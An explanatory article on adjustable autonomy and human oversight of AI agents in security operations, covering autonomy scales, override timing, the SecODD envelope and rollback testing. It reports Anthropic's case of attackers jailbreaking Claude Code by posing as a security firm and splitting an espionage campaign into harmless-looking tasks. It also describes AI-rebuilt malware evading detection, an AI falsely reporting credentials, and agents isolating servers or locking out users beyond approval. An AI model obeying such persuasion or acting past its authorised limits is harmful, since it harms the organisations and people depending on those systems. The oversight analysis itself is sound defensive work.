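# Human oversight of AI in cyber defence: adjustable autonomy, escalation, and whether people intervene effectively

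## What does it mean to adjust an AI system's autonomy?

Adjustable autonomy means that a person, a rule or the machine itself can change, during operation, the share of decisions the machine makes alone. Engineers developed most of the vocabulary for undersea vehicles, aircraft and robots. Adjustable autonomy now matters in practice for cyber defence, the protection of an organisation's computers, networks and data against attack, because defensive software increasingly acts on alarms as well as raising them. *Cyber Shield* (2026), from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a national programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response".

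"Agentic" refers to AI agents, which rely on an AI model, typically a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, to interpret a situation, make decisions and take actions through other software. This definition comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

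Automation also works without a person. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design standards from the US aviation regulator, defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. A script that blocks every internet address on a blacklist fits that definition. For autonomy, which requires more, Ali and Fransen (2025) start from a NATO definition in *Set of ACR development guidelines*, a report for the Dutch research organisation TNO. Under that definition, an autonomous system understands higher-level intent and can choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, although oversight may still be present. They think autonomy is worth its added complexity only where conditions vary, and that scripted rules work better in a stable and predictable setting.

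### One alert, from detection to recovery

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Suppose that in the middle of the night, a SOC's AI agent detects something renaming files in bulk on an important server. This could be ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files, often giving each a new ending, so that its operators can demand payment. It could equally be an approved migration, in which the company's engineers rename files as they move them to a new system. Every minute of waiting would let ransomware encrypt more files, but cutting the server off during a migration would stop legitimate work and might leave the data half moved.

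Detection comes first, and software nearly always decides what is suspicious because nobody can read the raw logs of a large network as they arrive. It collects the logs and compares them with known signs of attack or with normal behaviour. People influence these decisions beforehand by writing the rules and setting the thresholds, such as the point at which file renaming counts as suspicious.

Triage means sorting alerts by whether they deserve attention and how soon. The analyst on the night shift can do it by working down a queue, or software can score the alerts, merge duplicates and close the ones that look harmless. Closing an alert is also a decision. If the agent files the renaming under routine maintenance, it will have made the most consequential decision of the night with almost no record of it, and no person will look at the renaming.

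Then a person or an agent has to investigate which account started the renaming, whether there is a change ticket (the record that approves planned work), and whether the renamed files still open. An agent can run these queries in seconds, but it may miss the deciding fact, for instance that the engineers postponed last week's migration and never updated the ticket. Phoning the engineers would clear that up, provided someone answers.

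Containment means an action that limits an attack's spread, such as isolating a computer or suspending an account. Much of the technology for doing this without a person already exists. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes "playbooks", which are predefined workflows that run when certain conditions are met, and automated actions that block addresses, isolate machines or revoke access with minimal human input. For the server, the options include watching a little longer, suspending the account and taking the machine off the network. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and isolating an important server is hard to classify as one.

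Recovery means returning systems to normal by restoring files from backup, resetting passwords and reconnecting the server. A machine can restore the files. An organisation can decide separately whether the agent or a person judges if the server is clean enough to reconnect.

The wider aim of all five steps is cyber resilience, the ability to keep essential functions running during an attack and to recover and adapt afterwards. Isolation is therefore an awkward remedy, because it protects the rest of the network by removing a function the defenders are trying to preserve. Ali and Fransen define autonomous cyber resilience as a system's ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and disruptions without direct human control. They place this ability in a subsystem that often runs a continuous loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, with a shared store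 of knowledge.

### Ten levels and four stages

Early thinking about how to divide work between people and machines assigned each task to one or the other. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed the strengths of each, which invited designers to allocate tasks this way. That choice was too crude for the remote-controlled underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that Sheridan and Verplank studied in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They proposed a scale of ten levels, from full human control to full computer control.

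The best-known version of the scale is the slightly reworded one in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases that version and applies it to the decision whether to isolate the server.

| Level | What the computer does | At the server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The analyst decides and disconnects the server by hand |
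| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The agent lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three, one of them isolation |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends isolation and leaves the rest to the analyst |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It isolates the server once the analyst agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It isolates the server in two minutes unless the analyst objects |
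| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It isolates the server and pages the analyst |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The analyst finds the server offline and has to ask why |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The analyst may or may not get a message |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | No objection from the analyst has any effect |

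The steps between levels are uneven. Up to level 4, the computer only advises. If an analyst does not respond, the isolation does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the computer's power to act hardly grows, but the person knows less about what it did.

Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* accepts this but explains that the 1978 report was not meant to provide such guidance. The report was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and the book adds that a taxonomy of levels "can take many different forms". The numbers are therefore best read as labels for different arrangements. They don't imply that level 6 is twice as autonomous as level 3, or that a good system should move up the scale.

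The ten levels mainly describe who chooses and carries out an action, but much of the work in a SOC comes before that. Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, so a single number can't describe the whole task.

For the server, the agent might gather logs, tickets and file samples without being asked, so the first stage would be highly automated. It would also analyse them, but it would show the analyst the evidence for both explanations and let the analyst weigh it, which is a middling level of automation. It would stay at level 4 for the choice of action, recommending one option. Once the analyst accepted, software would apply the isolation on every relevant firewall at once, making the last stage close to fully automatic.

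How capable a system is and how much an organisation allows it to do are separate matters. An old-fashioned playbook that isolates any server on which more than a thousand files change name in a minute gathers one number and does almost no analysis, yet it chooses and acts with no person involved. It has far more authority than a sophisticated agent that can only recommend actions. A description such as "our SOC runs at level 7" specifies neither capability nor authority. Here, an autonomy level means a stated degree of machine authority over one kind of action, from suggesting it to carrying it out without review. The same agent may have one level for suspending an account and another for isolating a server.

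Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An analyst who used to read the logs now has to judge a recommendation based on them, which calls for a different kind of attention.

### Who changes the level

With fixed autonomy, the level the designer sets does not change. For example, an agent limited to recommending isolation never performs it, regardless of the time or how many analysts are on duty. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes several known limitations of automation to fixing its types and levels at the design stage.

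A person can also adjust the level of autonomy during operation. The usual example is an aircraft autopilot, where the pilot can raise or lower the level of automation at any time. Human-factors researchers call this kind of automation "adaptable". In the SOC, a shift leader who knows that a server is being migrated overnight might restrict the agent to recommendations on that server until morning.

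A rule can also change an agent's autonomy automatically. It might let the agent suspend accounts whenever no analyst has been active for ten minutes, or forbid it to isolate certain servers during the last days of the financial year. A rule can also depend on the time of day. An agent's independence is most useful at night, when few people are awake to respond, but that is also when its mistakes go unnoticed for longest. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 is that organisations may want to run agents in office hours first and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

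Finally, the machine can adjust its own level. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, reserve the term adjustable autonomy for roughly this case, in which an entity varies its own autonomy and transfers control to others, usually people, in key situations. They consider whether and when to transfer control to be arguably the field's fundamental research problem. One approach is to have the agent learn this from experience. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) presents an agent that uses human feedback to model its own competence and, over time, uses that model to find the best level of autonomy for each kind of situation. Such an agent working in security might find that analysts nearly always accept its account suspensions but often reject its server isolations, and would then keep asking for approval before isolating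 servers.

The older literature uses "adaptive" both for adjustment by a rule and for adjustment by the machine's own judgement. Separating the two is useful because a reviewer can read a rule in advance, but not the learned estimate behind a machine's judgement.

An organisation has to assign the authority to change an AI system's level of autonomy. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, distinguishes the level from the authority over it. That authority also has degrees. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* compares a computer that suggests a change in who does what with one that mandates it. The direction of the change also matters. An agent that can only lower its own level, by asking for help when its evidence conflicts, stays within the authority its owners granted,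 but one that can raise itself from level 5 to level 7 already has level 7 authority, even while it is set to level 5.

### In, on and out of the loop

Practitioners and regulators usually describe autonomy by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of deciding and acting, rather than by ten levels. The NCSC's advice, as given in Turner's report, uses the three usual positions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human review at the time.

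Level 5 on the older scale is clearly in the loop. Levels 6 and 7 are on the loop only if someone is there to supervise. If an agent isolates a server and pages an analyst who is asleep, the human is out of the loop, even if the system was designed to have one on the loop. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that, for higher-risk activity, the agency recommends named responsibility for the agent's operations, real-time monitoring, and the ability to intervene when the agent behaves unexpectedly. Without these measures, describing a system as "on the loop" doesn't ensure that anyone can step in.

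Human-factors research uses "out of the loop" in an older, separate sense, to describe an operator who has lost touch with a process because automation has been running it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and reduce the problems this causes. An analyst can be formally in the loop but out of it in this psychological sense, for example when approving isolations all night with little idea of what is happening on the servers.

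Escalation means handing a decision from an automated system to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. The agent escalates when it refers the decision about the server to the analyst, and the analyst escalates by waking the head of infrastructure. An override is a human decision that stops, changes or undoes what the system proposed or did.

The effect of an override depends on when it comes. If the agent needs approval before it acts, the analyst can refuse the isolation and the migration continues undisturbed. But the renaming also continues while the agent waits, so requiring approval is a poor choice if the cause is ransomware.

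A veto lets an analyst stop an action that the agent has already announced or begun. For example, the agent may have started a countdown to isolating a machine, or it may have suspended an account and be about to cut the network connection. The analyst has to notice the action, understand it and object in the time that remains. A two-minute window is too short if the analyst needs ten minutes to find the relevant migration ticket.

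Review after the event cannot prevent the original mistake. In the morning the analyst reads that the agent isolated the server at ten past three, reconnects it and changes the rule that led to the mistake. That may well be enough when the agent has suspended an account, but it helps much less when isolating the server has corrupted a half-finished migration. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, but somebody would still have to reconnect any server the agent had already isolated.

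## Why does cyber defence put pressure on human approval?

When an AI agent in a security operations centre asks an analyst for permission to isolate a server, the analyst can cause harm by answering too slowly or by answering wrongly. Careful checking makes a needless shutdown less likely, but gives a real attack more time to spread.

### How fast intruders spread

The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the period between first access and the move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells detection and response software, reported that the average for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. It calls the average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies about 48 minutes for that year.

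A vendor drew these figures from intrusions it observed. An intrusion that defenders stop on the first machine has no breakout time, so the average covers only the intruders who got further. It also shows little about how much the times vary. If a few slow intrusions pull the average up, most attackers need less than 29 minutes.

CrowdStrike presents the fall in breakout times alongside an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, disputes the connection because CrowdStrike's own graph shows breakout times falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Fast attacks are also much older than generative AI. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. Whatever the cause, no analyst can investigate an alert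 in 27 seconds.

Some attacks cause damage without spreading. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes a campaign that abused a victim's access to AI models to make nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, at large financial cost.

### An intrusion campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it believed to be the first large cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. They told Claude that they worked for a security firm and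 were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign, to approve the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorise the use of stolen credentials, and decide which data to take. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

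The attackers kept a human in the loop, and this hindered them very little. The agent could sit idle while someone read its report, because the target was not getting harder to break into in the meantime. A defender who pauses for ten minutes gives the intruder ten more minutes to act. Mistakes also did the attackers little harm. Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results, but these errors broke nothing they depended on.

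Anthropic based its estimates on activity it could see in its own product, which it also sells to defenders, so this too is a vendor's account. Its later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), finds that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, with people still choosing targets and reviewing what the agents stole. One intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting access tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Neither time is directly comparable with breakout time, which ends when the attacker reaches a second machine. But the two cases suggest AI helps attackers at least as much by letting them work on many victims at once as by speeding up each intrusion.

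It is less clear how common such attacks are. Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones, and MalwareTech, writing in the same month, called AI-automated attacks extremely rare. That judgement may be going out of date quickly. In November, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) gave advice on attacks built with "agentic offensive frameworks", and NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) followed in December.

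### The race as a sum

Defenders contain an intruder before the first breakout only if:

*time to detect + time in the queue + time to decide + time to act < time to spread*

Detection starts when the intruder first gains access and ends when an alert is raised. The alert then waits in the queue until someone opens it. The decision stage includes the investigation and any approval, and the action stage lasts until containment takes effect.

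Suppose that software raises an alert after three minutes, the alert waits for twelve, an analyst takes ten to investigate and approve, and isolating the machine takes five. The total is 30 minutes, one minute longer than the average breakout time. If an agent picks up the alert at once and investigates in a minute, and the analyst then takes four minutes to approve, the total drops to 13. Removing the analyst as well cuts it to nine, which is still far too slow for a 27-second breakout. In this made-up case, most of the saving comes from shortening the queue and the investigation rather than from removing approval.

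Organisations often lose more time after the decision. MalwareTech stresses that the 29 minutes must cover the time from first alert to containment, and that in many organisations the SOC doesn't control the remedy. Other departments have to discuss it first, and the whole process can take days. If the remedy takes 30 minutes, it is too slow to beat an average attacker, even when an AI system triages alerts in milliseconds. MalwareTech complains that many sellers of AI for SOCs ignore this delay.

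Attackers can also delay detection, and faster approval does not help against an intrusion that has raised no alert. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer recognised.

Defenders can also give analysts more time to think by slowing the intruder down. MalwareTech recommends giving every machine a different local administrator password, protecting stored credentials, and stopping most machines from connecting directly to one another. An intruder then needs longer to reach a second machine, or never reaches it. The argument is persuasive, but the work is slow and many organisations have put it off for years.

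The first breakout to a second machine is bad, but containment at minute 40 may still save the other thousand machines. The harm from each further minute depends on what the intruder can reach, so any calculation of how long is too long to wait has to account for that reach.

### When the defence causes the outage

Security software needs deep access to the machines it protects, so its mistakes can do the kind of damage that attackers do. On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee distributed an update that misidentified svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus on many computers running Windows XP. The software quarantined or deleted the file, according to its settings. Affected computers restarted over and over or lost their network connections, so administrators often had to repair them one at a time, in person. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery.

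The Microsoft Defender error of 13 January 2023 was milder. After an update, a rule meant to stop Office macros from calling certain Windows functions began to match harmless shortcuts, and Defender deleted them from desktops, taskbars and Start menus. The programs remained installed, but many office workers had no obvious way to open them. Organisations that ran the rule in audit mode, which records matches without blocking anything, kept their shortcuts. Microsoft quickly corrected the rule and published a script to recreate the missing shortcuts, but it could not restore all of them.

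On 19 July 2024, a faulty update made CrowdStrike's software crash Windows on about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. People often add this outage to this list, but the software had not classified a healthy system as infected or acted to contain a threat. The outage is evidence about how vendors test and release updates, not about how often an automated defender would isolate the wrong server.

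McAfee's and Microsoft's errors are closer to that question, because in both, software mistook something harmless for a threat and removed it without asking anyone. Neither involved an AI agent weighing evidence, but they show that one wrong judgement, copied to every machine that receives the same rule, can do far more harm than an analyst who misreads one alert. They also show that undoing an action can take much longer than performing it. An agent that checks each machine's circumstances might avoid some of these errors, but a thousand agents running on the same model could easily make the same mistake.

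### The case for letting defensive AI act alone

A modest version of the case for acting without human approval doesn't depend on AI. MalwareTech argues that some alerts are so rarely false that they should immediately trigger a response that isolates the computer and locks the account. The post's main example is credential dumping, in which an intruder copies password data from a computer's memory. Most products that monitor individual machines can already respond this way. MalwareTech's reason is that someone can always reconnect a computer afterwards, but "you can't un-ransom a network". This seems right for an employee's laptop, but the argument is weaker for a server in the middle of a migration, and weaker still if a faulty rule isolates every laptop in the company on the same morning.

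An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, goes further, arguing that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person occupies the "decide" step, and that an adversary who removes that step will win. Its evidence is the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software vulnerability and its first observed exploitation. The tracker's average fell below a month in 2025, then below a week and below a day in 2026. This is mainly an argument about patching, where an AI-written fix may wait for human review while attackers already have a working exploit.

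The piece recommends treating reversible and irreversible actions separately, rather than allowing autonomy everywhere. It also argues that a reviewer who approves whatever the machine proposes adds delay without adding safety. Its account of the adversary is less well supported. The attackers in Anthropic's 2025 case kept humans involved in decisions and still ran a campaign against thirty organisations.

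An attacker may also deceive the defending system. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that the 2025 campaign worked because its operators convinced a model that a hostile task was authorised. It concludes that the check on an agent's authority should sit outside the model, so that an attacker can't get past it by persuasion. A defensive agent with power to isolate servers would be an attractive target for the same trick. An intruder could make a healthy payroll system look infected and so cause the defenders to shut it down.

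### Britain's argument for caution, and its plan for machine speed

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why defenders can't simply copy attackers. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) opens with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, adds that an attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware contacts its operator. Defensive work often has no such signal. If a network is quiet after a firewall change, the change may have stopped an intruder, or there may never have been one.

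Failure also has different consequences for attackers and defenders. A failed attack may achieve nothing, while a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that some board members consider a defender who accidentally takes the company's systems offline hardly better than an attacker who does it deliberately, and the defender is the one they can confront.

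Chismon suggests judging each use of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk work such as summarising threat intelligence. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, a commentary from a small British consultancy, summarises the NCSC's safe starting point as tools that advise people, cover a limited set of systems and make changes that are easy to undo. Chismon considers making autonomous defensive action safe enough to deploy an unsolved problem.

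The same agency is nevertheless trying to build it through the NCSC's Cyber Shield, which would pair "red" agents that probe systems for weaknesses with "blue" agents that defend them in real time. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the owners of critical infrastructure would keep control of the agents working on their systems. The plan has six functions, including sharing what agents learn between organisations and blocking malicious domains across the country. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities does not, and the NCSC accepts that parts of the plan need significant research.

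The timetable is not firm either. The NCSC attached no dates to the programme, but Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, wants the capability working within five years. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) collected reactions, mostly from security companies with products to sell. A director at Illumio doubted that defence would run at true machine speed while organisations still depended on old infrastructure and slow patching. The head of penetration testing at CybaVerse said that organisations breached today mostly fail at basics such as strong passwords, which a faster agent would not necessarily fix.

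## How is autonomy set for each defensive action?

For each action an agent can take, an organisation has to decide whether the agent may take it alone. In published designs, this depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone could undo it, how sure the agent is, and which asset is at stake. For example, few organisations would want the same rule for suspending a trainee's account and suspending the account that runs the payroll, even though both may take the same command.

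*AgentSOC* (2026), a design for automating a security operations centre (SOC) with AI agents, sets autonomy mainly by the impact of each response. Its software checks each planned response against limits on business disruption, sends high-impact ones to analysts and runs the rest automatically. Before any response takes effect, a dry run produces a log and a way to reverse the changes.

Approval does not make an action easier to undo. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorises it. For example, a manager's approval does not make a deleted backup recoverable. Undoing an action can also depend on people. In *Beyond Zero* (2026), a security design that covers both staff and AI agents, users can lift some blocks by passing an extra check, but only the security team can lift others, perhaps after interviewing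 the user and the user's manager. Removing a block that needs the security team could take a working day, though imposing it takes a second.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that catching mistakes afterwards cannot be enough if the harm is irreversible and larger than the organisation will accept. The organisation must either deny the agent permission to take the action or send the action through a separate process with its own authorisation. In a SOC, this would apply to wiping a server that has no backup.

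How confident an agent must be before it acts depends on the action. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a SOC agent that cannot reach a verdict until it has evidence from at least two distinct sources. On recorded network data containing known attacks, its precision was 0.91, so about one in eleven of the events it flagged was harmless. That error rate may be tolerable for disconnecting laptops that someone can reconnect in minutes, but not for disconnecting servers. The agent needs a person's approval before it changes any infrastructure.

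### The operating envelope in SecODD

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, turn these considerations into rules that an auditor can check. They borrow the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. For a defensive agent, they define the operating envelope as:

*ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P*

A is the set of asset classes, T the time windows, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the possible responses. The multiplication signs stand for every combination of the four, and the envelope is the subset of combinations that the organisation authorises. For example, an organisation could let an agent isolate laptops at any hour but isolate test servers only in quiet periods. Five asset classes, four time windows, three data levels and seven responses would give 420 combinations.

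Their cautious example envelope lets the agent observe, raise alerts, slow connections and isolate single machines, but only on systems outside live production. The agent may not revoke credentials across the organisation or act during maintenance, migration or deployment periods. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, it can only advise. It needs explicit permission in advance for sessions that touch sensitive personal data.

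Confidence enters through an exception rule rather than as one of the four sets. The rule can temporarily widen the envelope when the circumstances justify it. In the paper's example, a severe sign of ransomware combined with a fresh attestation, meaning recent proof that a system is in the state it should be in, might let the agent isolate a production machine that the ordinary rules protect.

The envelope fixes where and when the agent may act, and four control states fix how:

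- **Advisory:** the agent proposes an action and a person decides.
- **Reversible automated:** the agent acts, and someone can undo the action within a set time. The example is quarantining one machine, which someone can reverse within minutes.
- **High-impact automated:** the agent acts on permission granted in advance, and people must review the action afterwards. The example is freezing an account that a critical program uses to log in to other systems.
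- **Halt:** the agent stops and keeps only a minimum of authority.

Alarms, overrides and failed updates can move the agent from one state to another. Kang and colleagues define the high-impact state by advance permission, but they also require two people to approve high-impact actions that affect identities or customer-facing systems. This makes the state unclear, because a human is still in the loop if both people must approve each action before it happens.

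### Could anyone have stopped it, or undone it?

To check whether an on-the-loop supervisor could really step in, Kang and colleagues make human intervention a quantity to measure:

*P(int) = the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within the time limit, given the control state and the time*

Suppose the time limit for a valid override is two minutes. In drills, the day shift meets it in 19 of 20 cases and the night shift in 8 of 20. The probability of a valid override in time is therefore about 0.95 by day and 0.4 by night, even though the agent and its control state are the same. The organisation might reasonably let the agent isolate servers during the day shift but only recommend isolation at night.

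The estimate comes from logs of analysts acknowledging alerts, tests of the override channels and records of who was on call. In an audit, the 95th percentile of override times must fall within the limit. A SOC should count unanswered alerts as failures, because calculating the percentile only from overrides that arrived would leave them out. The measure also has little to do with judgement. By the paper's standard, a dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can understand the action as well as stop it, but an analyst can click to acknowledge an alert without understanding it.

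Rollback is tested in a similar way. Every reversible action must have a rehearsed way to undo it, and every high-impact action must have a documented fallback. If a rehearsal fails or recovery exceeds its time limit, the agent loses its authority until a new test succeeds. Recovery time is measured from the start of the rollback, so it excludes the time taken to notice the mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly isolates a server at 3:10 a.m., the morning shift notices at 8:00, and reconnecting it takes four minutes. The server is offline for almost five hours, but only the four minutes count towards the limit.

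A qualified operator must also be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels, because an intruder who controls one could otherwise keep a misled agent running.

For accountability, SecODD has a record for each party with its role, authority, duties and evidence. A SOC supervisor, for instance, has the authority to suspend the agent and the duty to rehearse overrides, and drill records supply the evidence. The vendor has to test the agent within its envelope and disclose known limits. After an incident, a score summarises how much responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the agent:

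*L = α × [action outside the envelope] + β × (1 − P(int)) + γ × [due-care conditions broken]*

Each square bracket equals one if the statement inside it is true and zero if it is false, and policy sets the weights α, β and γ. The seven due-care conditions are a declared envelope, provision for human review, independent testing, tamper-evident logs, prompt safety updates, rehearsed overrides and rollbacks, and incident reports at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days. The paper presents the score as a way to organise an investigation and doesn't use it to calculate damages. The score has no term for the size of the harm, so it could be the same for a blocked web address as for a hospital system taken offline.

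### Two failures on paper

One of the two test scenarios in SecODD closely resembles the case of the renamed files. An agent detects mass file renaming on a critical application server. It isolates the server, ends the server's sessions and freezes the account the server uses to reach other systems. The renaming turns out to be an approved migration, and customers lose a service because of the agent's response.

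In the paper's audit, the action falls outside the envelope because the organisation had never recorded the migration window. The action passes the checks on evidence, override and rollback. A person could have intervened in time, and the team had rehearsed the rollback, yet customers still lost the service. Most of the blame goes to the deploying organisation for failing to tell the agent about planned changes.

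The audit also classes the whole response as reversible, although freezing that kind of account is SecODD's own example of a high-impact action. If the response had been labelled high-impact, it would have needed approval from two people, and the override check might well have failed. An organisation that labels its own actions has an incentive to choose the label with fewer requirements.

The proposed remedies are to drop the agent to advisory mode when information about planned changes is missing, to require two independent signs of ransomware, and to suspend the agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of asset. The first is hard to apply to the server because the engineers postponed their migration without updating the ticket, so the calendar shows nothing planned for tonight. A real attack wouldn't appear on the calendar either. If an empty calendar counts as missing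 information, the agent loses its authority whenever ransomware strikes, but if only an unreachable calendar counts, the agent cuts the server off in mid-migration.

Requiring a second sign of ransomware besides mass renaming is more useful. An agent can distinguish encrypted files from renamed ones in seconds by checking whether a sample still opens. The exception rule should also require a second sign, because mass renaming alone could otherwise be mistaken for the severe ransomware sign that permits isolating production machines.

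In the other scenario, the organisation has let an agent revoke anyone's credentials. Maintenance leaves some clocks slightly wrong, so the one-time login codes that depend on them begin to fail. The agent misclassifies the failures as an attacker trying stolen passwords in bulk, and locks out many legitimate users. It escalates to a human only after acting, so this time the override check fails as well as the envelope check. Kang and colleagues would remove organisation-wide revocation from the agent's powers and require approval from both the SOC supervisor and the owner of the identity system. Meanwhile, the agent could limit login attempts, require extra proof of identity or block particular sources.

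The paper applies its own rules to assumed facts and does not measure a working SOC, so the passes and failures show how an audit would run, not how often it would catch a bad action. According to the paper, the thresholds and weights still need calibrating against override drills, real incidents and agents running in shadow mode, in which they record what they would have done without doing it.

### Levels from a formula, and levels from system health

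Mohsin and colleagues calculate autonomy instead of listing permissions. Their framework has five levels, from manual work at level 0 to near-complete independence at level 4, and a formula for a task's autonomy A:

*A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)*

C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Trust is a weighted average of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty. Human control is *H = 1 − A*.

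Isolating the server, for example, has a complexity of 0.5 and a risk of 0.9, and both weights are 0.5. If trust is 0.5, A is 0.65, which falls in a gap between the ranges for levels 2 and 3. If trust rises to 0.9, A becomes 0.93 and the task reaches level 4, although wrongly isolating the server would do as much damage as before. At full trust, A is 1 whatever the risk. The formula can also give values outside its scale, such as −1 when complexity, risk and both weights are 1 and trust is 0.

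The written descriptions of the levels are more sensible than the formula. At level 2, for example, a system waits for an analyst before isolating a critical server. The team also tested the approach in an attack-and-defence exercise on a simulated port, where an AI assistant called CyberAlly helped the defenders. Analysts first checked everything it produced. As it proved accurate, they let it handle phishing emails and some low-risk containment under supervision, and they reversed some blocks it had made by mistake. Average response time reportedly fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. The analysts reportedly gave CyberAlly more autonomy because their confidence in it grew, not because of a calculated value of A. The exercise therefore offers some support for raising autonomy gradually, but very little for the formula.

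*Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy for systems that repair themselves, such as those on naval ships. At the low level, software mainly keeps logs and takes no action that could interfere with operations. At the medium level, it may make limited configuration changes but needs approval for several other actions. At the high level, it makes high-stakes decisions and adapts its own rules. The paper advises owners to start at the low level and raise it as the system gets better at tracking its own condition and the mission's priorities. The right level may also depend on the system's current health.

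They also want responses in proportion to the risk, which sometimes means doing nothing. A ship under attack may need to keep its radar running even if an intruder has probably compromised it. Their demonstration program, OpPic, shows a vehicle's operator a picture of the route and regularly restarts its components from clean copies so that malicious code can't persist. Before restarting the main component, it shows a countdown with buttons to restart immediately or postpone, though not indefinitely. If the operator has already switched to the backup component, OpPic delays restarting the backup, because the switch suggests that something is wrong. OpPic therefore uses rules for particular actions, although the three levels describe whole systems.

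### Earning authority and losing it

An agent's record should influence what it may do, but organisations need to decide which record counts. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), written by two people at an AI start-up, proposes promoting an agent one skill at a time. The agent moves up only if people correct it less often than they did three review periods earlier and the correction rate is below a fixed limit. If a validated quality score exists, the agent must pass that too. A person must authorise each promotion, but demotion is automatic.

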